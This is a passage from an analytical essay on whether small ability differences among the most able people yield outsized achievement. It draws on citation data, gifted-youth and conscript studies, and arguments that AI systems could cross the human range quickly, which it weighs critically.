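This is strong evidence against a power law that covers most successful people. It is weaker evidence about the very top, which is the group the argument from Einstein concerns, because the cut-off depends on where the lognormal fits. Power laws often describe only the last few percent of a distribution, and Zhukov and colleagues never tested a tail smaller than the top 20%. A power law that began at the top 2% of biologists would have failed this test even if it described those few people perfectly.

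Some of the swimming totals may include relay medals, which four swimmers win together, although Zhukov and colleagues write that they excluded relays. The highest total, 77 points, matches Michael Phelps's 23 golds, 3 silvers and 2 bronzes, a count that includes his relay medals.

Zhukov and colleagues divided the records into periods, 13 of which had enough people to analyse. The lognormal was the best fit for nine. The power law was the best fit for pilots who entered combat in 1940 and for swimmers and fencers from 1980 to 2016, and the geometric curve was the best fit for biologists whose first grant came between 1996 and 2000. The researchers attribute most of these exceptions to circumstances. Well-trained German pilots met less prepared opponents early in the war, Phelps and a few others dominated modern swimming, and the NIH budget roughly doubled around 2000, which made grants easier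 to win.

The explanations are plausible, but some of the results behind them are fragile. All three curves passed for the modern fencers, of whom only 42 remained. For the modern swimmers, the p-values were 0.065 for the power law and 0.055 for the lognormal. The lognormal also passed comfortably for the biologists. More reassuringly, British swimmers also had a lognormal tail, and the lognormal usually still fit best when Zhukov and colleagues drew random groups of 56 American swimmers to match the size of the British group.

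They interpret a lognormal tail as a sign of "Relative-Fairness", in which skill has repeated chances to accumulate. But any factors whose effects multiply can produce a lognormal, including money, good equipment and luck. They also had no record of how many missions a pilot flew or how many proposals a scientist submitted, so an unusually high total may partly reflect unusually many attempts.

### How small differences multiply

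Shockley's explanation for the spread among scientists was that publishing requires many things at once. A scientist must be able to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, profit from criticism, find the determination to submit the paper, and persist in making changes. Stanford's *How to publish* puts this as a formula, in which productivity is the product of a researcher's ability in each task:

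P = F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈.

A researcher who is 50% better at each of the eight tasks produces about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). One who is 10% better at each produces more than twice as much. If output depended on the average of the eight abilities instead of their product, the first researcher would produce only 1.5 times as much.

How likely anyone is to have such an advantage depends on whether the eight abilities are correlated. Suppose a person one SD above average at a task is 1.2 times as good at it as the median person. If the abilities are independent, strengths and weaknesses partly cancel, and someone one SD above average in total output produces about 1.7 times the median. If a single general ability drives all eight, someone one SD above average in that ability produces 1.2⁸, or 4.3 times the median. For the career papers of Daniel and Todd's physicists, the figure is about 1.8, so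 modest, independent and normally distributed differences in ability would almost be enough to explain the spread in their output.

Psychologists don't agree that abilities multiply. Daniel and Todd report that a recent meta-analysis of studies of ordinary jobs favoured adding traits such as intelligence and personality rather than multiplying them, which would give a thin tail. Those studies provide little evidence about science, where a brilliant result is worth almost nothing if nobody writes it up.

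Shockley also suggested that people differ slightly in how many ideas they can consider at once. Suppose an invention requires bringing together four particular ideas. Someone who can hold seven ideas in mind has 35 possible groups of four, and someone who can hold eight has 70, twice as many. Both suggestions come from a part of his paper that he called speculation, and he had measured neither the eight abilities nor the number of ideas people can hold in mind.

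### Chains of steps

Some work fails entirely if one step fails. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, and the economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 "O-ring theory" of production after the seal. *Leaky Pipelines* connects Shockley's eight factors with this theory. If every step of a task must succeed and all the steps are equally reliable, the chance of completing the task is the reliability of one step raised to the power of the number of steps.

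| Reliability of each step | Completes 10 steps | Completes 100 steps | Completes 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Two workers who get each step right 99% and 99.9% of the time would look almost identical on a test of single steps. On a task of 10 steps, both usually succeed, and even perfect reliability would add little. On a task of 100 steps, the second worker succeeds about two and a half times as often. On 1,000 steps, the first almost never succeeds, while the second succeeds more than a third of the time. Claim B, that output rises steeply with ability, can therefore hold for long tasks but not short ones, even with the same two workers. The rise is also less steep when workers can check and repeat steps, and scientists can often repeat a failed experiment.

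In a simple model of aerial combat, every fight ends in victory or defeat, and a pilot's first defeat ends his career. A pilot who wins a fraction p of his fights can then expect p/(1 − p) victories, which is 9 if he wins 90% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Raising his chance of winning by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, makes his expected score eleven times as high. The real air war was much more complicated, but the model shows how a pilot with hundreds of victories could be only somewhat better in any one fight than a pilot with ten.

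Kremer's theory also implies that reliable people will work with each other, since one careless colleague would waste the efforts of the rest. A scientist's record then partly reflects the quality of their laboratory.

### Resources, markets and credit

Early success also brings money, assistants and attention, which make later success more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect in 1968, after the verse "For whoever has will be given more" in the Gospel of Matthew.

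A standard illustration uses an urn holding one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. Both colours start with the same prospects, yet the final share of red is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. In one run out of five, one colour ends up with at least 90% of the balls. If the balls were grants and the colours were scientists, an observer might mistake the result for a difference in talent. When new colours keep entering the urn, the same kind of process can produce a power law.

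Grants are moderately concentrated in top departments. Zhukov and colleagues calculate that scientists in the top 10 biology departments won 31% of the NIH awards in the sample, and those in the top 10 computer science departments won 28% of the NSF awards. It is unclear from these shares alone whether good departments help their staff win grants or hire people who would have won them anywhere.

Markets can magnify small differences further. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen analysed markets in which a seller can serve another customer at almost no extra cost and a mediocre product is a poor substitute for a good one. In these markets, small differences in quality bring enormous differences in sales. A novelist, for example, can sell millions of copies of one book, and readers who want the best thriller have little reason to buy the tenth best.

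Scientific credit rewards coming first, so a physicist who reached every result a month before her rivals could collect all the credit in her field while advancing its knowledge by only a month. The steep rise that matters for a jump in AI capability is in what a system can get done. Records of credit, sales and grants exaggerate that rise to the extent that they reflect prizes for coming first.

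### Luck and a stable personal factor

Lottery winnings are extremely heavy-tailed even though every ticket has the same chance. To find out how much of a scientist's record is due to this kind of luck, researchers need data on repeated attempts by the same people.

Sinatra and colleagues used such data in a 2016 study that Daniel and Todd describe in detail. It draws on more than 450,000 papers in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, and covers 2,887 physicists who published regularly for at least twenty years. The model treats the citations to each paper after ten years as a product,

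citations = Q × p,

where Q belongs to the scientist and stays constant throughout a career, and p is luck, which the model draws afresh for every paper from the same distribution for everyone. The number of papers, N, also varies between scientists. All three quantities are lognormal by assumption. Sinatra and colleagues rejected a simpler model in which all scientists had the same Q.

A single paper's citations depend more on luck than on Q. One SD of luck multiplies them by about 2.6, and one SD of Q by about 1.6. But luck averages out over a career. The median scientist in the model writes about 28 papers, and the average luck across that many papers typically differs from its expected value by only about 23%. Differences between whole careers therefore come mostly from Q and N.

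Daniel and Todd go further and attribute the differences in total citations primarily to Q. This doesn't follow from the numbers they report. Total citations are N times Q times average luck, so N and Q affect the total in the same way, and N varies more than Q, with one SD multiplying it by about 1.8. Q is the better candidate for explaining who writes outstanding papers. When Sinatra and colleagues tried to predict Nobel Prize winners from their early careers, estimates of Q did better than total citations, while the number of papers did barely better than chance.

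Q includes anything that raises a physicist's citations consistently for decades, such as a famous department, well-known co-authors or a fashionable speciality, so it is not a measure of ability. It also may not be perfectly constant. Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that scientists have "hot streaks", short periods in which their work does unusually well. A streak is equally likely to begin at any point in a career.

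### Past output and predictable output

Daniel and Todd distinguish output as it turned out from the output that someone could have predicted in advance. The second can have a much thinner tail. If output is intelligence multiplied by luck, and the two are independent, then the best prediction from intelligence alone is

E[output | intelligence] = intelligence × E[luck].

Average luck is the same for everyone, so the predictions have the same shape as intelligence. Output can therefore have a very heavy tail, and depend partly on intelligence, while the predictions follow a bell curve. If each extra SD of intelligence multiplied output instead, as in the imaginary population of the first section, the predictions would be lognormal.

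Daniel and Todd's clearest evidence that predictable output also has a heavy tail comes from science. Past citations predict future ones, and mathematicians' scores at school olympiads predict their later work. The predictions are rough, though. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from a scientist's first 20 papers and used it to forecast a standard citation index. The forecast was wrong by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of the scientists who went on to write more than 70 papers. Daniel and Todd still guess that predictable output has a moderately to extremely heavy tail in much complex work. They say the guess rests more on general impressions than on the studies they reviewed, and that the review made them slightly less confident.

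Data on physicists suggest roughly how much of the variation in citations is predictable. In the fitted model, the top 1 in 10,000 physicists by career citations have at least 25 times the median number, but the top 1 in 10,000 by Q have only 5.5 times the median Q. If all physicists wrote the same number of papers, a prediction based only on their exact Q values would give the top 1% 3.1% of citations. The actual share is 7.2%. Citations may well understate the importance of the greatest work, since physicists now use special relativity without citing Einstein's 1905 paper.

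## Whether differences among the most able predict achievement

Citation records alone can't test claim B, because the test requires measuring the ability of people who are already exceptional before they produce the achievements being predicted.

On a popular view, such a test would find no effect. According to Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, many people believe that the benefits of a higher IQ level off at some point, usually put at 120, a score that about 1 person in 11 exceeds. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) name the psychologists Donald MacKinnon, Joseph Renzulli and Howard Gardner among those who have suggested a threshold. On this view, a scientist needs enough intelligence to master a field, and beyond that, achievement depends on persistence, originality and luck. If that is right, claim B is false among the most able, which is where the argument from Einstein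 depends on it.

The hypothesis is hard to test with ordinary samples because they include too few people from the top 1% of ability to compare the most able of them with the others on outcomes as rare as patents.

### Quarters of the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), an American project now at Vanderbilt University, avoided this problem by looking for exceptional children directly. In the 1970s it found 1,650 thirteen-year-olds in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning, using the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for students about four years older.

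Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) compared the top and bottom quarters of this top 1% on doctorates, income, patents and tenure (a permanent university post) at one of the 50 highest-ranked American universities. The top 1% starts at the equivalent of an IQ of about 135, so everyone in the comparison was far above the supposed threshold. In SMPY's data, 13.2% of the top quarter obtained patents, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter, and 10.5% of the top quarter had incomes in the top 5%, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010), which SMPY's list *Principal Publications on Key Topics* places under "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified", concludes that it is inaccurate to say ability differences stop mattering beyond some point.

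Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) found that differences in ability at age 13 predicted scientific creativity even among people with the same highest degree. The study grouped participants by degree and compared ability quarters within each group. The result suggests that high scorers' advantage doesn't come only from getting into good doctoral programmes and being trained there.

Another objection, which a commenter on Stewart-Williams's essay attributes to the writer Erik Hoel, is that 95% of SMPY's participants had some form of academic acceleration, such as skipping a grade. That could explain part of the gap between the participants and the general population, but it cannot easily explain the gap between the top and bottom quarters unless the top quarter had much more acceleration.

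### One in ten thousand

Between 1980 and 1983, SMPY selected a rarer group of children, who had scored at least 700 out of 800 on the math section of the SAT or at least 630 on the verbal section before age 13. Either score put a child in the top 1 in 10,000. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, followed 320 of them to about age 38, using an earlier survey to find their degrees and online searches to find their jobs, patents and publications. Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016), in *When lightning strikes twice*, did the same for 259 equally high scorers from a talent search at Duke University, up to age 40.

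| Group | Doctorate | Patent | Tenure at a research-intensive university |
|---|---|---|---|
| US population | 2% | 1% | – |
| SMPY, bottom quarter of top 1% | – | 4.8% | – |
| SMPY, top quarter of top 1% | – | 13.2% | – |
| SMPY, whole top 1% | 23% | – | 4.1% |
| SMPY, top 1 in 10,000 | 44% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Duke, top 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 9% | 4.3% |

The tenure figure for the whole top 1% comes from *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014), which followed that group for about four decades. That group therefore had at least ten more years to get tenure than the other two.

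People in the rarer groups were clearly more likely to earn doctorates, but the results for patents are mixed. SMPY's top 1 in 10,000 were only slightly more likely to hold a patent than the top quarter of the top 1%, and the Duke group was less likely. The patent comparison is not a fair one, because the top 1% had qualified in mathematics, while many people in the rarer groups qualified through their verbal scores. Kell and colleagues found that those with stronger verbal than mathematical ability tended towards the arts and humanities, where few people patent anything. A defender of the threshold could still argue that ability stops mattering at around the top 1 in 400 instead of at IQ 120, and the evidence for a continuing rise is weaker above that level than within the top 1%.

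*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, compared people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on an exam before the age of 13 with 586 graduate students from top-ranked American programmes in mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences. By their mid-thirties the two groups were about equally successful, so the single exam had predicted future success about as well as years of university selection. The result also suggests that an extreme childhood score isn't necessary for that level of success, although the graduate students had the advantage of having already committed themselves to science.

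Output among the 320 was extremely uneven. Seven people received more than 77% of the group's grant money, and one of them received $9 million. Three people produced nearly 44% of the software contributions. Only 59 had published a peer-reviewed article in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Some of this spread may reflect differences in ability that the test could not measure, since the 21 people who took degrees in physics or astronomy had averaged 740 on the mathematical part at 13, only 60 points below the maximum. Most of the spread probably has other causes. These people chose very different careers, and Kell and colleagues list commitment, interests, personality and opportunity as things that ability scores leave out.

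### Olympiad contestants and unequal chances

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a harder test than the SAT. Each country sends up to six school students, who attempt six problems over two days for a maximum of 42 points. Agarwal and Gaule (*Invisible Geniuses*, 2020) linked contestants' results to the mathematics they later produced, and concluded that people who excelled as teenagers were especially capable of advancing knowledge. 80,000 Hours notes that IMO scores predict later publications. Every contestant is among the best young mathematicians in their country, so scores would not predict publications if extra ability stopped mattering anywhere near IQ 120.

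IMO scores do not measure ability alone. Contestants often train for years, and a student keen enough to do that may also be keen enough to become a mathematician. Enthusiasm could therefore explain part of the link between IMO scores and later achievement.

Output can vary even when ability, as measured by the score, is the same. Contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores.

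Studies of the top 1% also suggest that opportunity affects achievement. Lubinski and colleagues collected doctorate rates from three of them. In the study that Lewis Terman began around 1920, 27% of the men and 4% of the women earned doctorates. The rates were 30% and 5% in a study launched in 1960, and 28% and 24% in SMPY's cohorts from the 1970s. The rate for women rose about fivefold between the last two studies, while the rate for men barely changed. The ability of women in the top 1% is very unlikely to have changed that much, so wider opportunities must explain most of the rise.

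### Top earners in Sweden and its neighbours

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Sweden, where until 2010 the army tested young men before conscription. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked the test scores of about 59,000 men to their wages. The men took the test at 18 or 19, and the wages cover eleven years around the age of 40, according to the paper's description of its data in Wash Park Prophet (2023). Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that it stayed at about 1 SD above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Ability also levelled off with rising occupational prestige, but less strongly. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, professors and judges were unrelated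 to their cognitive ability.

Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected something like this. They reasoned that moderately able people greatly outnumber extremely able ones, so when luck and early advantages matter a lot, most people who reach the very top are moderately able people who were lucky. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* traces this reasoning to a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu.

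The more important point for claim B is that the study measures average ability at each level of pay, whereas claim B is about how much people achieve at each level of ability. The two can give very different results. For example, if 10% of 100 exceptional people and 1% of 10,000 ordinary people reach high pay, there are 10 exceptional and 100 ordinary high earners. If luck alone then lifts a tenth of the high earners in each group to very high pay, 1 exceptional and 10 ordinary people get there. Average ability plateaus, because it is the same among high and very high earners, yet an exceptional person is ten times as likely as an ordinary one to reach very high pay.

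Finnish data also showed no plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts and found that average ability rose more and more steeply towards the top of the earnings distribution. Men in the top 1% of earners averaged the 80th percentile on the cognitive test, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings, who were only 8 above men at the 80th. The pattern also held when Terviö looked at average earnings for each level of ability, which is the comparison claim B requires. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) extended the work to Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country. In both countries the slope was steepest in the upper tail, and very low scores were almost absent among top earners (abstract quoted in Cowen, 2024, *IQ matters more at the very top*).

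Terviö calls the difference from Sweden a mystery. He suggests that the countries may separate business income from wages differently, or that future top earners in Sweden took the test less seriously, but he isn't convinced by either explanation. A low test ceiling could also explain the difference, since Sweden reported scores on a nine-point scale and about 15% of the men scored 8 or 9. However, Finland used a nine-point scale too, and the Finnish curve kept its shape when Terviö replaced that scale with a nearly continuous score.

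We can learn little about discovery from these studies, because wages reward bargaining, the choice of industry and managerial rank. A physicist whose work changes the field may earn less than a competent banker. Terviö also cites a study by Aghion and colleagues that linked the Finnish test to patents, which are a measure closer to discovery. About 7% of the men with the highest score on the visual-spatial part were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

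### How steep the slope is

SMPY's top 1% can be used to estimate roughly how much the chance of obtaining a patent rises with ability. If ability is normally distributed, the average person in the top quarter of this group is about 0.7 SD above the average person in the bottom quarter. People in the top quarter were 2.75 times as likely to obtain a patent as those in the bottom quarter, so at that rate each additional SD of ability would make a patent about four times as likely.

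Output itself need not rise fourfold with each SD of ability, because only people above some level of inventive output get a patent, and a small rise in a group's average can greatly increase the number who clear a high bar. If inventive output, or its logarithm, follows a bell curve within each quarter, average output has to rise by only about 0.55 SD to lift the share with patents from 4.8% to 13.2%, or 0.75 SD of output for each SD of ability. Among the physicists in the previous section, one SD of output meant about 1.8 times as many career papers or 2.4 times as many citations. If inventors vary as much as physicists do, each SD of ability multiplies output by about 1.6 to 1.9.

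This estimate is a little less than the doubling in the imaginary population of the first section, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. It could be too low, because scores at 13 are an imperfect guide to adult ability. PsyPost's *Early giftedness rarely lasts into adulthood, large developmental study finds* describes a study in which only about 23% of children with high scores at twelve still had them in their late teens. If the adult gap between the quarters was smaller than the gap in their test scores, each SD of adult ability must have mattered more. The estimate could also be too high, because children with better scores may have had richer parents or been more interested in science.

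If a slope of 1.6 to 1.9 continued all the way up, the most able person alive, at about 6.4 SD, would produce five to nine times as much as a good expert at 3 SD. Nobody has data to check this. The conscript tests distinguish people up to about 2 SD, and SMPY's rarest group begins at 3.7 SD. A random sample of 320 people from the top 1 in 10,000 would probably include nobody from the top 1 in 10 million, and the SAT could not have distinguished such a person from others with full marks. The IMO may distinguish people at higher levels, but it only tests how well they solve problems that somebody has already solved. There are too few people at Einstein's level to calculate a slope with any test.

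## Arguments from similar brains and exceptional scientists

Nobody has measured how steeply achievement rises among the most able people, so writers who expect a jump past the human range rely on two informal arguments. They infer from the similarity of human brains that AI systems would cross the human range quickly (claim C), and from Einstein's lead over his rivals that a small gain in ability near his level has large effects (claim B).

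### The similar-brains argument

In *My Childhood Role Model* (May 2008), Yudkowsky drew two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On the scale he preferred, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end of a line that continues far to the right, with the village idiot and Einstein almost touching. He was measuring distance in the "space of brain designs". All human brains have the same main parts, such as the hippocampus and the cerebellum, and he thought any genetic differences between Einstein and the village idiot amounted to "engine tweaks". The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds", and he compared AI progress to a train that doesn't stop at "Humanville Station".

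The argument has three premises:

1. Human brains differ very little from one another in design, compared with how much they differ from other animals' brains or from possible machines.
2. The difference in design between two brains shows how much work a developer needs to raise an AI system from the level of one to the level of the other.
3. Developers keep up their pace when their systems reach the human range.

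If all three are true, AI systems will cross the human range quickly.

A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. If sharing these parts made two brains close, an AI system at the level of a mouse would already be close to Einstein. Yudkowsky could answer that brain design also includes size and wiring, and that people resemble each other in these far more than they resemble mice. But he would then need a way to add up the differences and estimate how much work a developer would have to do to overcome them.

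tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, attempted a conversion of this kind (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or factor of ten). It uses the number of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has an SD of up to 17% of the mean. Brain volume, a stand-in for neuron count, accounts for at least 5% of the variance in intelligence test scores. If neuron count caused all of the variance instead of 5%, its SD would have to be √20, or about 4.5, times as large, which is 76% of the mean. A person 6.5 SD above average, the expected best of 10 billion, would then have 1 + 6.5 × 0.76, or about 6, times the average number of "effective" neurons.

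The formula that makes this distance look short also gives a negative number of effective neurons to everyone more than 1.3 SD below average, about 1 person in 11. If the ingredients of intelligence multiply instead of adding, the count stays positive, each SD of ability roughly doubles it, and the genius has nearly 100 times the average. A commenter on the post asked whether the ingredients add or multiply, which IQ scores can't settle.

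### Breaking a machine and improving it

The weakest premise is that if two designs are similar, getting from one to the other takes little work. As Grace (2015) argued in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, the smartest people may just have better copies of the same design.

Grace uses an analogy to argue that the similarity between weak and strong performers doesn't show that a new design will progress quickly from one level to the other. In a yard of rocket cars that look alike, some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely move. Someone building their own car might conclude from this similarity that once it reaches two miles per hour, it will soon be racing. But a slow car in the yard may have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could repair in an afternoon because the car is already designed. Engineers needed about two centuries to get from the first crawling cars to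 rocket cars. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, and that nobody thinks an AI system at the level of a dead person is almost at the level of a living one.

Grace also gave a reason to expect large differences between people however hard it is to design a better brain. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection slowly removes them. Suppose, for illustration, that each person acquires one new mutation that harms the brain and that selection removes 1% of the existing ones per generation. The population settles at about 100 harmful mutations per person, where selection removes them as fast as they arrive. The number varies by chance with an SD of about 10, so a few people have 70 and a few have 130. The spread would be the same whether designing a better brain were easy or nearly impossible, so a developer can learn little about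 that difficulty from it. AI Impacts makes the same argument and compares brains with runners' bodies, which also share one design. It estimates that the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

Grace acknowledged that human variation would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain. AI Impacts lists other findings that would support the similar-brains argument. If people were becoming more intelligent because of new brain structures, such improvements would seem easy to discover. If brains that spent more energy on thinking were much more intelligent, larger AI systems would probably be much more capable too.

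Harmful mutations may not explain all of the variation. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) observes that faults in general properties of the brain, such as the efficiency of its neurons, should make a person worse at almost everything. Yet some people are brilliant in many fields but bad at mathematics. Faults confined to particular circuits might produce that pattern. Grace's reply requires only that mutations could have caused much of the variation, not that they explain all of it.

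Matthew Barnett's *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) combined this reply with a distinction between how fast people learn and what they have learned. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, has practised for hours a day since he was five, so his advantage over a casual player is weak evidence of how fast he learns. If most of the human range on a task comes from practice, a machine might cross it quickly by practising more. By Barnett's figures, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, trained on about 100 million games, while Lee had played about 50,000. Practice explains much less of Einstein's lead over his colleagues, since they had also studied physics for years.

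### How wide the human range might be

People who think the human range is wide have also opposed the similar-brains argument directly. AI Impacts found that in one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the contestants scored zero while someone scored 100. Other defenders of a wide range argue that in programming, fiction or mathematical research, the typical practitioner is closer to a beginner than to the best in the world, and that most people could contribute nothing to an open problem in theoretical physics. The physics example is weak evidence because even the best physicists have failed to solve open problems, so most people would fail at them however narrow the human range was.

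Chess is a fairer example because everyone plays the same game. Its Elo ratings measure how often one player beats another, and each extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. Ratings can be roughly estimated as near 0 for a player who moves at random, 1,000 for a typical regular player and 2,850 for Carlsen. Carlsen is nearly twice as many rating points above the typical player as that player is above random moves. But his odds of beating the typical player are about 42,000 to 1, while the typical player's odds against random moves are about 300 to 1. How much of the range lies above the typical player therefore depends on the scale.

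In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander tried to reconcile the similarity of human brains with the decades chess programs took to go from weak human play to champion level. Grace's explanation accounts for differences between people, but it didn't satisfy him. He still found it hard to believe that the step from an average person to Einstein could compare with the step from a mouse to an average person.

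He also considered whether people play chess with mental hardware built for something else. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft, so she has to build a slow calculator out of the game's blocks. Weak chess players might be in her position, while strong ones might use more of the brain's real power. Driving is a problem for this explanation. It relies on abilities that evolution favoured, such as recognising moving objects, yet Alexander had the impression in 2017 that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst and the best human drivers.

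A machine might also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car, for example, might have perfect reflexes but be unable to cope with ice. Alexander was surprised that these strengths and weaknesses so often average out to a level within the human range. One commenter replied that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance of winning, so nobody holds one in, for example, compiling spreadsheets.

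Alexander's remaining explanation was that the range of human intelligence really is immense. He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach 20 would need another 45 years at the same pace to reach 200. He found the idea shocking but could think of no better one. He also noted that brain volumes in a sample of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. An immense range of intelligence wouldn't guarantee slow AI progress, because evolution would have had to create that range quickly, which suggests that general intelligence is easy to scale up once it exists.

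None of these explanations is well established, but the similar-brains argument fails even if we don't know which one is right. Human brains are much alike, but we can infer very little from that about how much work a developer needs to get an AI from one person's level to another's.

### The argument from Einstein

In *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, dated 6 May 2024, Towards Keeperhood relies on what one exceptional person achieved. The argument has four premises:

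1. Einstein's brain differed only slightly from those of the next best physicists, and he didn't have several times their training.
2. He achieved far more than they did.
3. He did so because he was more able, and not mainly because of luck or a talent confined to physics.
4. At least some AI designs respond to small changes as the human brain does.

If so, a small change to an AI system near Einstein's level could greatly increase what it can accomplish. The post's other example is the mathematician John von Neumann. Towards Keeperhood claims that Einstein did more in 1905 than any other twentieth-century scientist except von Neumann did in a lifetime.

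Towards Keeperhood claims both that Einstein has only a slight lead and that human intelligence has a heavy tail. These claims are consistent because the paper distinguishes the brain's settings from the intelligence they produce. In its account, a slight change in the settings produces a large change in intelligence, which produces an even larger change in achievement.

Towards Keeperhood suspects that the change in settings behind the step from +5.4 to +6.4 SD is smaller than doubling the computing power used to train an AI model. Yet that doubling might not turn a model at the level of a great physics professor into an Einstein. One explanation Towards Keeperhood offers is that there may be a "grokking cascade" near genius level, where grokking means a sudden improvement late in training. Another is that small changes may help brains more than they help transformers, the design behind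 current language models.

The change may also only look small. On a normal curve, about 1 brain in 30 million reaches +5.4 SD and about 1 in 13 billion reaches +6.4 SD, so someone searching for better settings at random would need about 430 times as many attempts to find a +6.4 SD brain. Developers search far more cleverly than that, but a small change in the finished design can still be very hard to find.

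### Evolution and abstract physics

One commenter on the post doubted that the same thing would happen in AI, because evolution never optimised people for abstract physics. Yudkowsky had similarly written in *My Childhood Role Model* that humans are adapted to hunt deer and argue over the meat, and that it is amazing Einstein could use such a brain for physics at all. If most brains are badly tuned for physics, a few lucky changes could make one person much better at it. AI developers, by contrast, train their models on mathematics and abstract reasoning, so they have probably already made most of the easy adjustments.

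The commenter offered some evidence that Einstein's gift was specialised. Von Neumann apparently envied his intuition for physics, while Einstein lacked von Neumann's mathematical skill, and neither seemed superhuman at making money or changing politics. Another reader replied with an anecdote: von Neumann disputed a date with a world-famous expert on Byzantine history, and a book proved him right. This shows an exceptional memory but gives little evidence about whether he could have matched Einstein in physics.

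If the objection is correct, a jump is less likely in mathematics and physics, the fields the argument takes its examples from, because developers have already tried hard there. A jump would still be possible. As the commenter conceded, somebody might tune an AI system for a task that everyone had neglected, or invent a much better method of tuning.

### The effect of being first

Another objection is that Einstein's lead looks large because he was first. Suppose two physicists work on the same problems, which take about five years each, and one physicist is 5% faster. She finishes a typical problem three months earlier. If each physicist's time per problem varies with an SD of one month, she comes first on 98% of the problems and gets nearly all the credit. If the SD is two years, she comes first on only 54%. A slightly faster physicist can therefore get almost all the credit, but only when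 the time needed to solve a problem is fairly predictable.

Either way, she advances knowledge by only a few months. To judge what Einstein contributed, we need to know how long physicists would have taken to reach the same results without him.

Towards Keeperhood's most detailed case is light quanta. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light comes in discrete packets, or quanta. He suggested three experiments to test the idea, including one on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Robert Millikan's experiments on this effect confirmed Einstein's predictions, yet in a 1917 work Millikan insisted that the theory had no basis. Einstein's 1921 Nobel Prize was for the law of the photoelectric effect, and the citation didn't mention quanta. Most doubts ended only in 1923, when Arthur Compton discovered that X-rays behave like particles when they scatter off electrons.

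Physicists who still rejected the idea more than a decade after reading it were unlikely to have been within three months of publishing it themselves, so this case is good evidence that Einstein had more than a narrow lead. It doesn't show that his lead was 18 years, because only one other physicist had to think of the idea, no matter how many others would have rejected it.

Defenders of the argument can also reply that an AI system slightly more able than every human could solve problems just beyond the best humans, which nobody would have solved yet. People would already have solved most of the problems that a slightly less able system could solve. Output might therefore rise more steeply with ability just above the human range than within it.

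How steeply the return to ability rises depends on how many problems lie just beyond human reach. If, for illustration, there were 50 in each tenth of an SD above the best human, a system 0.2 SD ahead could solve 100 problems that had defeated everyone, which would look like a sudden leap. To solve more, it would need further gains in ability. Researchers could look for this effect among humans by checking whether the return to ability gets steeper near the most able person in a field.

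### Used-up discoveries

One commenter argued that if a slight lead near Einstein's level is so valuable, physics should have produced more Einsteins since 1905, because far more people now work on it. The commenter concluded that the easy discoveries are gone and that a comparable breakthrough now requires more ability than Einstein needed.

The best person in a larger field should be better, by an amount that depends on the tail of the distribution. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) shows that, for large n, the expected best of n random draws grows in proportion to n^(1/α) under a power law, but only to √(ln n) for a tail like that of a normal curve. If ability is normally distributed and a field grows from 10,000 to a million people of the same average ability, the best person rises from about 3.9 to 4.9 SD above the mean. If each SD doubles output,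 the new leader produces about twice as much as the old one. If output instead follows a power law with α of 1.66, the new leader produces about 16 times as much.

No living physicist appears to have achieved 16 times as much as Einstein. Either discoveries have become harder to make, the tail of output is thinner than that power law, or the additional physicists are less able on average than the earlier ones.

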